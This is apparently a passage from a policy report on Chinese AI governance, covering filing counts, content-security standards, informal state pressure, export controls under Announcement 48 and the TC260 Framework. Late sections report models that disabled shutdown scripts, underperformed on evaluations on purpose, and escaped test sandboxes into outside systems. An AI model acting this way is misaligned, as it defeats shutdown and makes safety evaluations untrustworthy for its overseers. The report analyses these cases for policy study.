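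| Date | Services with a completed national filing | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not reported in the study |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

National filings have grown more than sixfold since August 2024, but local registration, the lighter procedure, is now growing faster. In 2025 the authorities completed 446 national filings and 330 local registrations. In September and October 2026 they completed 133 national filings and 224 local registrations. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving thorough review for high-risk models. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, then head of the CAC, promised to improve the process and cut companies' costs. Local registration relieves the national office,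 but it sorts products by whether they rely on a filed model, not by how dangerous they are.

The CAC has also begun to publish new categories of filed services. In July 2026 it announced seven services that run on mobile phones, including Apple Intelligence, as reported in Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). Its latest notice adds three more phone-based services and one service for human-like interaction. These categories describe where a model runs or how it behaves towards users, and neither singles out the most capable models.

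Enforcement against companies that skip the procedure has become more visible too. In April 2026 the CAC started a national campaign against abuses in AI applications, and its first phase targeted missing filings and registrations, among other violations. In that phase, the Mondaq article reports, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. The figure does not separate missing filings from other offences, so the number of companies that skipped the procedure is unknown. It does suggest that a company can put a service online without an accepted filing, and that the authorities then have to find it and take it down. A small developer might escape notice, but a large one would be very unlikely to.

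ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) points out that the totals equal neither the number of models that Chinese companies have developed nor the number of companies in the industry. The totals also don't show how many filings were refused, because the government publishes only the successful ones. One lawyer doubted that a company could really fail. If officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts its model and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. Even a strict regulator could therefore accept nearly every applicant in the end.

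Models missing from the register prove little about how often the CAC refuses registration. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which counted 305 models in China in May 2024 and found that about 45% had completed registration, leaving roughly 168 without it. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, perhaps with no plan to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had registered, about 108 other models would still be unregistered. Their developers might have been waiting for the CAC, using the models internally, selling them only to businesses or giving up on them. Nobody can calculate a refusal rate without knowing how many had applied.

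The length of the wait would be a better measure of the regulator's power, and one filing number may indicate how long Apple waited. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) lists Apple Intelligence as number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 and gives its filing date as 8 July 2026. The digits 20250616 look like 16 June 2025. They cannot be the date of acceptance, but if they are the date of submission, the procedure took nearly thirteen months. ITHome does not explain the digits, and Apple may have changed its product or its arrangements with partners during that time. Even a confirmed wait of thirteen months would not show which risk had caused it. Submission dates for a few dozen services, with the reasons for each round of retraining, would be much better evidence of the CAC's influence than the growing total.

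### From guidance to standard to test

If the filing works as a licence for public chatbots, officials could use it to enforce parts of the Framework. To show that they do, a researcher would have to trace a sentence in the Framework to a standard with a measurable requirement, and then find that requirement in the filing. The researcher would also have to show that officials began testing for it only after TC260 wrote it into the Framework, because the Framework cannot have caused a test that already existed.

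Harmful content is the best candidate for soft guidance that the filing system enforces. Version 1.0 of the Framework warned that a model without robust safeguards may produce illegal or damaging output when a user gives it harmful input. The filing checks for this. The October 2023 draft standard set pass marks for training data and for answers on sensitive topics. TC260 issued a final version in February 2024, and a recommended national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. Bit Wise reports that a technical standard also covers the annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions that applicants submit.

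This supports part of the case for strong guidance. If officials use a recommended standard to decide whether a chatbot may launch, the standard gains practical force whatever its legal rank.

The soft text in this case was the draft standard, though, not the Framework. The draft came out eleven months before version 1.0 of the Framework, which restated a concern that officials had already built into the filing. The same committee, TC260, wrote both documents, so it is not surprising that they share priorities.

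The labelling of AI-generated content, which Sheehan and Singer use to show how fast guidance can become binding, has a similar history. China's 2022 rules on synthetic media already required conspicuous labels on content that might mislead the public. TC260 published a voluntary guide to labelling in August 2023. The CAC released a draft mandatory standard in September 2024, the same month as version 1.0 of the Framework, and the standard became binding in 2025. Labelling went from voluntary guidance to a mandatory standard in about two years, but that guidance was the 2023 guide, not the Framework. Labelling also doesn't depend on the filing. The Mondaq article lists it among the duties that providers must keep meeting after launch, and a mandatory standard has legal force of its own.

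The relevant provision on catastrophic risk is the principle in version 3.0 that developers should prevent loss of control. For the filing system to enforce it, a standard would have to specify, for example, how to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer or evade shutdown, and what result counts as a failure. Officials would then have to ask for the result before accepting the filing. No public account of the filing describes such a requirement. None of the five documents that Bit Wise names is an assessment of dangerous capabilities, although that list may be incomplete. A standard that only told developers to pay attention to loss of control would not be enough, because it would not include a test that a model could fail.

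Risk grading is the closest thing to a way for the filing system to enforce the soft guidance. TC260's July 2026 draft on grading AI applications could eventually lead to stricter tests for more dangerous systems. For those tests to enforce the guidance, the final version would have to include loss of control or weapons among its criteria, and the CAC would have to use the grades in the filing. If the final version instead grades applications only by their users and sector, a very capable model in a low-risk application might face no extra test.

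So no provision can be traced from the Framework to a filing test. For harmful content, filing tests are based on a standard, but that arrangement is older than the Framework. For loss of control, the Framework contains a principle, but no corresponding filing test is known.

Time explains some of this. Version 3.0 is only three months old in December 2026, and the filing standard took four months to go from draft to TC260's final text and about two years to take effect as a national standard. At that pace, a test based on version 3.0 might arrive between early 2027 and late 2028. Time explains less in the case of version 2.0, which gave new attention to weapons and loss of control in September 2025. TC260 could have issued a test in the fifteen months since then if officials had treated these risks as urgently as they treated content in 2023.

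Public documents also don't rule out unwritten tests. Since the CAC does not publish its questions, a tester could ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen without anyone amending a standard. Regulators would need the expertise to judge the answer, and their early record was poor. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of a meeting at which ByteDance staff explained algorithms to CAC officials with metaphors and simplified language. The agency has learned a great deal since, and outside testers may know more. Evidence that officials sent back even one filing over a dangerous capability would strengthen the case for strong guidance more than any further version of the Framework. The lawyers who prepare these filings are the most likely to have seen such a case.

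### What the procedure does not cover

Even a demanding test would cover only some of the systems that could cause a catastrophe. The Interim Measures apply only to public services, so a company normally needs neither a filing nor a registration to run a question-answering tool for its own employees. The same exemption covers a laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write code or design its successor. Much of the concern about loss of control relates to this kind of use, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. China's filing requirement begins too late to cover that period, whereas SB 53's reporting duties extend to internal use.

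It is less clear whether services for businesses are exempt. Zhang reads the Measures as exempting a wide range of applications for enterprises, institutions and universities. But the Measures do not define "the public", and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), sets out two readings. On the narrower reading, a provider can argue that it is exempt if it serves business customers it has identified in advance, strictly controls access and limits the AI to their internal use. On the broader reading, a standard product that any business can buy may count as a public service, and so may a product that customers build into their own products for outside users. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that authorities had interpreted the scope broadly and included some products meant only for enterprises.

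This uncertainty gives companies a reason to plan their business around the filing. Bit Wise suggested that some might concentrate on business customers, or launch abroad first while waiting for a result in China. The filing would then have a regulatory effect, because it changed what companies did, but their models might be no safer. For example, a specialised model for drug companies could be more useful than an ordinary chatbot to someone planning a biological attack, and on the narrower reading its developer could sell it to selected firms without any filing.

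The Measures also leave a gap for open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. They regulate the service and its provider. They cover a company that downloads an unfiled model and offers it to the Chinese public, but a developer that only publishes the weights has not obviously provided a public service. Read literally, the Measures do not require that developer to file, and the duty falls on whoever later builds a service in China. The Measures do not cover users outside China.

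A developer of open models may also run a public chatbot, which must pass the filing. This narrows the gap for Chinese users but doesn't close it. The filing covers a service together with its safeguards, including a list of blocked keywords that works outside the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that list or train it further. The line between using a filed model and making a new one is also unclear. According to the Mondaq article, no public rule specifies how much fine-tuning turns an application that needs only local registration into a service that needs the full filing. The CAC can order a company to take a chatbot offline, but it has no comparable way to recall weights that people have already copied.

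## Checking what Chinese officials achieve through informal pressure

A Chinese AI company that has passed the filing still depends on the state. It may need permits for later products, government customers, approval to list its shares, access to computing power and permission for its executives to travel. Officials can use this dependence to put *informal pressure* on the company, steering it through meetings, requests, warnings and unwritten instructions without making a formal decision.

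Informal pressure often starts with a meeting at which an official raises a concern. The official doesn't have to name a penalty. Managers must guess which future application for approval might stall if they refuse, and a concession can seem minor compared with a blocked share listing. Officials also use informal pressure to influence which computing hardware companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips.

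American officials also pressure AI companies, but a Chinese company has less chance of challenging that pressure in court. In a 2018 interpretation, China's Supreme People's Court excluded "administrative guidance" from the acts that a company can challenge, so a company has little basis for suing over an official's suggestion. Companies can't challenge some formal decisions either. Under the Foreign Investment Law of 2019, the outcome of a security review of an investment is final.

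Unwritten instructions are also hard to document. A published order is the best evidence, followed by a company's statement that officials asked it to act. News reports based on unnamed sources are weaker. The timing of a company's action is weaker still on its own, because companies often have commercial reasons to do what officials want.

### The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a public speech. On 2 November they summoned him and executives of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion. The regulators cited financial risk, though many observers also saw the suspension as punishment for the speech. Ant later agreed to restructure under closer financial supervision.

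The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested the ride-hailing company Didi delay its New York listing, but Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021. Within days the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022, and the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan. The official aim of these measures was data security. The review and the fine are on the public record, but the evidence for the earlier suggestion comes from press reporting.

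If that report is right, the suggestion failed and officials had to use formal powers to get what they wanted. The punishment probably made later suggestions more effective, since managers elsewhere could see the consequences of ignoring one. Neither case concerned catastrophic risk from AI.

### The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its Chinese developer, Butterfly Effect, had moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore before Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the business for about $2 billion. Several Chinese agencies began reviewing the deal in January, and in March authorities barred two co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC)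 then prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the purchase, which had already closed.

Officials wanted to keep the technology in Chinese hands. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that the NDRC claimed authority over a Singapore company because teams in Beijing and Wuhan had developed the product. A person briefed on the agency's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind, and that the order was more a warning against similar deals and a source of leverage before a Trump-Xi summit.

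Meta and Manus nevertheless unwound their deal. By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, ChinaTechNews, 2026).

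This is strong evidence that Chinese regulators can change what a company does. Meta had paid for Manus and begun to build its technology into other products, so it would almost certainly have kept the company without the order. But that order was formal, and it decided the outcome. The informal part was the travel restriction, which put personal pressure on the founders before any decision on the deal. The case also concerns ownership rather than safety, since an agent that could help someone attack a computer network is no safer under Chinese owners than under Meta.

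Chinese officials may also put pressure on companies by controlling their access to capital. IBTimes UK relays a report that American investors need government approval before putting money into Moonshot AI, StepFun or ByteDance. It also mentions plans to restrict Hong Kong listings by Chinese companies that use offshore holding structures. These accounts are second-hand, and they don't show that officials have used either measure to change how a company tests its models.

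### Talks about foreign access and a deleted list

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to their best models. The talks may or may not have included an instruction. The officials probably wanted to control the spread of valuable technology, dangerous capabilities, or both.

Z.AI still published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August, so the talks did not stop that release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by mid-November Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This is weak evidence that the talks had an effect, because Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025, and selling access to a closed model is an ordinary way to make money.

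The talks may have been part of drafting a rule. *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites state media as saying that officials began work on new export controls in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading AI companies beforehand. If the July talks were part of that consultation, the companies may have been influencing officials as much as officials were influencing them.

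Z.AI also removed its public list of software vulnerabilities. Official pressure is only an inference, because the removal alone doesn't show who wanted it. Officials could have had a reason to ask, since a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to attackers and to China's own security services. But Z.AI could also have decided on its own to remove the list because attackers might use it.

The law could also explain the removal. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 restrict publishing a software flaw before the maker has a fix, and restrict giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker. If the list broke these rules, Z.AI had a formal duty to take it down. It would help to know whether the flaws had been fixed and whether other companies withdrew similar lists at the same time. A statement from Z.AI that officials had requested the removal would settle most of the question.

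### Announcement 48 and its three tests

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. It contains a draft list of export controls, which has no legal force until the ministries adopt it, and a duty to register exports, which applied at once.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of the 23 that concern AI, it would prohibit the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The licensing rule for large models covers their weights, source code and architecture, along with important intermediate versions and techniques for training them or running them faster. The rule applies to any model that meets at least one of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare the Chinese models known in October with these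 tests.

| Test | Chinese models that meet it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Can miss very large models that use only some of their parameters at a time |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | A developer can choose a size just below the limit |
| A place in the global top ten | Uncertain, because the draft names no ranking body | Rankings disagree, and a place on one narrow list may be enough |

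The first threshold is the same as California's, but today it would catch no Chinese model. The second matters more because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a fraction of the parameters work on each piece of text. Engineers estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (those in use at a time), and T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B suggests 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. With 95 billion active parameters, a developer would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all 2.4 trillion were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A test based on parameters therefore covers large Chinese models that a test based on computation would not.

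The ranking test is the broadest. It can cover overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, training efficiency and safety. On a literal reading, a developer could need a licence because its model ranked among the ten safest in the world. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the ranking applies at the time of export, so a model's status could change between contract signing and delivery.

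Accounts of the draft differ on whether the size and ranking tests cover only models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The Straits Times describes the tests as applying to such models. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats training on important data as a separate ground for control, with its own exceptions, and Akin also lists the two separately. The law firms' reading is probably right, since both analyse the draft entry by entry. If so, Kimi K3 would meet the parameter test whatever data Moonshot had used to train it.

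The rule also depends on what counts as an export. According to the commerce ministry's published answers, which ITHome reprinted, installing a restricted model on infrastructure abroad counts, though an automatic licence may be available if the infrastructure is the company's own overseas cloud. Selling foreigners access through an app, a website or an API does not count. A Chinese developer could therefore serve customers worldwide without a licence if it kept the model's core technology in China.

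### Registration and the weeks after the consultation

Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty covers transfers of ownership abroad, licences for foreign use and changes that put Chinese technology under foreign control, including exports already under way. It is based on the Foreign Trade Law and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration gives the ministry information about the export but does not require the ministry's approval.

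ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It also sees the provision on foreign control, which officials drafted after reversing the Manus deal, as turning that case into a general rule. Under the final catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company moved its headquarters to Singapore.

Two leading developers complied quickly. On 23 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and foreign licensing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax confirmed to Reuters that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models. The evidence on DeepSeek is weaker because it comes from the CCTV account, which was presenting the new system as smooth and predictable.

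In both cases the duty seems to have changed what the companies told officials, while delaying them by a week at most. The companies registered open releases. The draft exempts technology that is already public, but weights are not public until a company first publishes them, so the exemption does not cover their first release. ChinaTalk points out that the form covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant for releases of this kind.

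The consultation closed on 15 November. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, reported its end and defended the controls but announced no final list. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a law-firm note dated 1 December, describes the final scope as undecided. Another law-firm note, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), is dated 3 December but describes the proposal as still under consultation, so the firm may have written the note some weeks earlier. On this evidence, the licensing rule was still a draft in early December and companies still had to register.

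Some companies changed their models in the meantime. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent, for example, reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. The draft would prohibit the export of AI that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, so developers had a reason to keep such abilities out of models they planned to publish.

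This is the most promising sign that Chinese officials have influenced a catastrophic risk, but the cause remains uncertain. In that report, none of the companies attributed the change to officials. They also had other reasons to act. The security company CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and American developers had been restricting their own most capable cyber models for months. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber and biological abilities would become strong enough to do real harm.

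The short interval between the draft and the releases doesn't rule out official influence. Leading companies already expected the controls during the earlier consultation, so they could have begun changing their models before October. Dated training plans would show when each company decided to remove the abilities, and internal messages might show why.

### Safety and keeping technology at home

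The commerce ministry presents the controls as a safety measure. It warns that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and says it wants AI to stay under human control. Parts of the draft fit that aim well. The draft would prohibit exports of the malicious-code technology and require licences for advanced tools that find software vulnerabilities. Its biomedical section would prohibit exports of techniques for giving pathogens new functions.

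The rule on model weights fits less well. Its tests measure size and rank, so a large model with no dangerous skill would need a licence, while a small model that excelled at hacking might not. Other entries in the draft protect chip designs and solar manufacturing, where China has commercial reasons to keep its methods at home. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that updating the catalogue is partly meant to stop core technologies from leaving the country. There is a precedent from 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok's American business.

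The draft's treatment of open models is harder to interpret. It promises automatic licences for open releases and exempts technology that is already public, an exemption that may even encourage companies to publish large models before the rule takes effect. Concern about misuse alone would not explain these terms, because users can strip the safeguards from published weights, and neither would a wish only to keep technology at home. Officials seem to want the influence and foreign users that open models bring, and to accept some loss of control in return.

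Exempting access through an API is consistent with both aims. The company keeps its technology, and it can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, which it cannot do after handing over the weights. ChinaTalk adds that Xi Jinping does not separate the two aims. In a 2020 speech he described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security. The draft therefore suggests that officials want to stop some dangerous tools from leaving China, but the main rule on frontier models looks designed mostly to keep valuable technology there.

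### Leniency as a use of discretion

The same discretion lets officials go easy on companies. Zhang argues that China's AI rules have been strategically lenient, giving the public little protection and signalling to the industry that the government wants growth. Her main evidence is how the Interim Measures changed between the April 2023 draft and the final July text.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
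|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop the output promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Products not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Explicit exemption |
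| Fine under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct | None |

The changes favoured developers, but not every change shows that officials put growth ahead of safety. Dropping a duty that developers could not meet is sensible under any policy. Developers won concessions on accuracy, deadlines and scope, but not on political control. The final text still required output to uphold "core socialist values".

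Announcement 48 seems to have followed a similar course. 聯合新聞網 reports that two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng said the published draft reflected several concerns companies had raised about a version from a few months earlier. The lawyers were speaking through state media, which had an interest in showing that officials listen. Still, their account matches the ministry's statement that it consulted major companies. Their account also supports Zhang's view that officials adjust demands that threaten the industry.

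Her argument weakens the case that guidance has strong practical force, but doesn't disprove it. A company that expects officials to relax a rule that slows it down has less reason to treat a recommendation on loss of control as an order. That expectation could change quickly after an accident or a shift in priorities, since officials would still have the powers they used against Didi and Manus.

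Those two cases leave little doubt that Chinese officials can block a product, reverse a completed purchase and hold a company's founders in the country. The officials' purpose remains unclear, because the cases involved data security and control of technology, and the clearest change in dangerous capabilities has several possible causes. The first licensing decisions under a final catalogue could help clarify that purpose. If the ministry refused a licence because a model could find serious software flaws, but approved a larger model that could not, it would be acting on danger. If refusals depended on a model's commercial value or the buyer's nationality, that would suggest the ministry mainly wanted to keep technology in China. In either case, export licensing would not restrict a dangerous model that a company runs only inside China.

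## Checking whether Chinese enforcement reaches beyond content control

Chinese officials can use the filing process to hold back a public chatbot. The standard applicants must test against covers speech, discrimination, business conduct and personal rights, but it has no test for weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. Officials have paid much more attention to those dangers since 2025, but mostly in documents that no authority can enforce.

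### The 31 risks in the filing standard

The version in force since November 2025 is a recommended national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). One appendix lists 31 risks in training data and model output. Another suggests how many test questions and blocked keywords a provider should prepare. The table shows the minimum for each risk multiplied by the number of risks under each heading.

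| Heading | Risks | Test questions | Blocked keywords | Questions the model should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | No minimum | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights, including two risks on privacy | 7 | 140 | No minimum | No minimum |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | No minimum | No minimum |
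| Left to the developer's choice | – | 870 | 7,500 | 160 |
| Total | 31 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 500 |

Only three of the eight risks under the first heading are plainly political: subverting state power, harming national security or the country's image, and separatism. The other five are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. The list as a whole covers more than political censorship, since discrimination has more entries than any other heading. The suggested keywords are weighted more towards politics than the list is, because each risk under the first heading needs twice as many keywords as each kind of discrimination.

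The main text requires at least 90% of sampled answers to contain none of the 31 risks. The testing appendix suggests two samples of at least 1,000 questions, one judged by people and the other by software. It also suggests that the model refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. Developers are expected to update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

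Similar rules apply to training data. A developer should sample each source and reject any with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. The suggested checks on the finished dataset include having people read at least 4,000 items, 96% of which must be acceptable.

The list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester might count bomb-making instructions as promoting terrorism, endangering national security or breaking another law, so a chatbot that gave them could fail. The cybersecurity provisions mostly protect the service from attackers, for example by having developers check the model for backdoors. They don't cover whether the model could attack someone else's network. No entry, even read broadly, covers a model that resists being shut down.

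An earlier version, TC260's technical document of February 2024, did mention these dangers. In it, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on whether a model could help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test or pass mark to this passage, and the version now in force omits it.

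The catastrophic risks moved from a document that applicants use in the filing to the Framework, which has no known role in it. Analysts who predict that Chinese guidance will harden into law expect the opposite. The drafters may not have meant to downgrade these risks, however. They had removed the passage by May 2024, when the draft national standard came out. Four months later, TC260 published the first version of the Framework, which dealt with many of the same dangers, and the drafters may have thought the subject belonged there. They also loosened some content rules. For example, the 2024 document required annotation rules for all 31 risks, while the current standard only recommends them.

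It is harder to tell how strictly officials apply the standard. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, from Bit Wise, explains the May 2024 draft, which had the same 31 risks. Developers run the tests themselves or hire an outside agency, though industry insiders said almost none had hired one. The draft did not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into misbehaving. Officials run separate tests after the developer's, so a good result on the developer's own questions does not guarantee approval.

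NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advised developers to exceed the draft's thresholds. It recommended 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of 97% instead of 95%, saying that provincial offices of the CAC often demanded higher scores. NetEase earns money when developers worry about failing, so it may have overstated the demands. If it was right, officials were getting more from companies than a non-binding text specified, as we would expect if guidance has strong practical force. But this evidence concerns content. If compliance firms also sold help preparing for questions about pathogens or hacking, that would suggest companies expect officials to ask about those risks. The firms' sales material would be an easy place to check.

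### Catastrophic risk in version 3.0 of the Framework

The September 2026 version of the Framework covers almost everything the filing standard leaves out. The table lists the main passages in TC260's Chinese text and shows whether each assigns anyone a task.

| Subject | Content | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | A call for vigilance, since AI may come to develop faster than people can foresee or control | Nobody named |
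| Loss of control | A principle in favour of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control | Nobody named |
| Catastrophic risk in general | A call for research on criteria that countries could agree on | Nobody named |
| Cyberattack | A warning that attackers could build and spread autonomous cyberweapons, and that agents could start attacks on their own while doing a legitimate task | Nobody named; the passage describes a risk |
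| Division of responsibility | A principle that each party's safety responsibilities should be clear | Model developers, service providers and users |

The Framework also has separate guidelines for model developers, application builders, operators and users. These come closer to assigning responsibility, but they are still recommendations to whole classes of companies or people. By contrast, the filing standard requires a provider to put a named person in charge of intellectual property. The Framework's principle on loss of control has no such requirement.

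Even so, its description of the danger is concrete. TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to stop, in some cases by altering or disabling the shutdown script. It also cites models that recognised they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. Western safety researchers describe the problem in similar terms, but the filing standard contains nothing similar.

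TC260 had warned since version 1.0 that AI could help people without expert training design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, finds that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks discussed in the United States. It also finds a much longer list of other concerns, such as threats to state ideology, the loss of cultural diversity and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies. Officials acting on the Framework could therefore prioritize many concerns other than catastrophe.

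One of the principles is to grade systems' risk by where people use them, how intelligent they are and how widely they are used. The OhmyNews commentary describes five levels, with more detailed rules to follow in each industry. If the filing came to use these grades, officials could treat a very capable model more strictly because of its intelligence, even in an ordinary application.

### Signs that official attention is widening

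In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, says the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, stopping it and recovering from it. Users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say.

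Although Reuters calls these points requirements, the document legally appears to be a statement of policy, which ranks below departmental rules such as the Interim Measures and carries no penalty of its own. The duty to improve is also hard to enforce, since almost any new monitoring tool would satisfy it. But the policy is evidence of intent, because the CAC, which runs the filing process, has now put its name to a document about loss of control.

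The most important development is a mandatory national standard on AI agent safety. Reuters reported in September 2026 that China had begun drafting it. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, believed it would be the first of its kind in the world. It will have no legal force until the authorities issue it and its starting date arrives. The labelling standard became binding about a year after its public draft. At that pace, an agent standard published in draft in early 2027 would bind companies in early 2028.

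Its effect will depend on the tests it contains. A standard that only required companies to give each agent an identity and limited permissions would resemble ordinary computer security. It could limit the damage an agent can do, but it would reveal little about whether a model tries to get around its limits. According to the OhmyNews commentary, China already has a document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026. The prefix GB/Z marks technical guidance, which has even less legal weight than a recommended standard.

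In 2024, the industry ministry's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, began running a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing language models. The early rounds dealt mainly with content, data security and ethics. Participation is voluntary, and no known rule requires a particular score before a product can launch. For catastrophic risk, the benchmark's main value may be the practice it gives a state institute in testing models from many companies.

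On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (closed environments that keep a program away from other computers), get around safety limits and attack real systems outside the test. Her remarks create no legal duty, but they are significant because the CAC can block a chatbot and because she described the behaviour so specifically.

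They also closely match an American incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Less than two weeks after Wang spoke, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Officials who fear foreign models may respond by strengthening China's network defences, without placing any new limit on Chinese developers.

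There are signs of interest inside the Communist Party too. On 30 September, Zeng Yi argued in a Central Party School newspaper that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until they can guarantee control over it, and warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Zeng is a scientist who directs an AI safety institute under the Beijing municipal government. He cannot give companies orders, but his readers include officials who might. Some of his advice would conflict with the industry's plans, since Tang Jie of the developer Z.ai has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as the company's goals.

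### What Chinese developers disclose

If officials had persuaded companies to take catastrophic risk seriously, the companies would probably be testing more for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders have trouble checking whether they are. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, wrote in October 2026 that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies.

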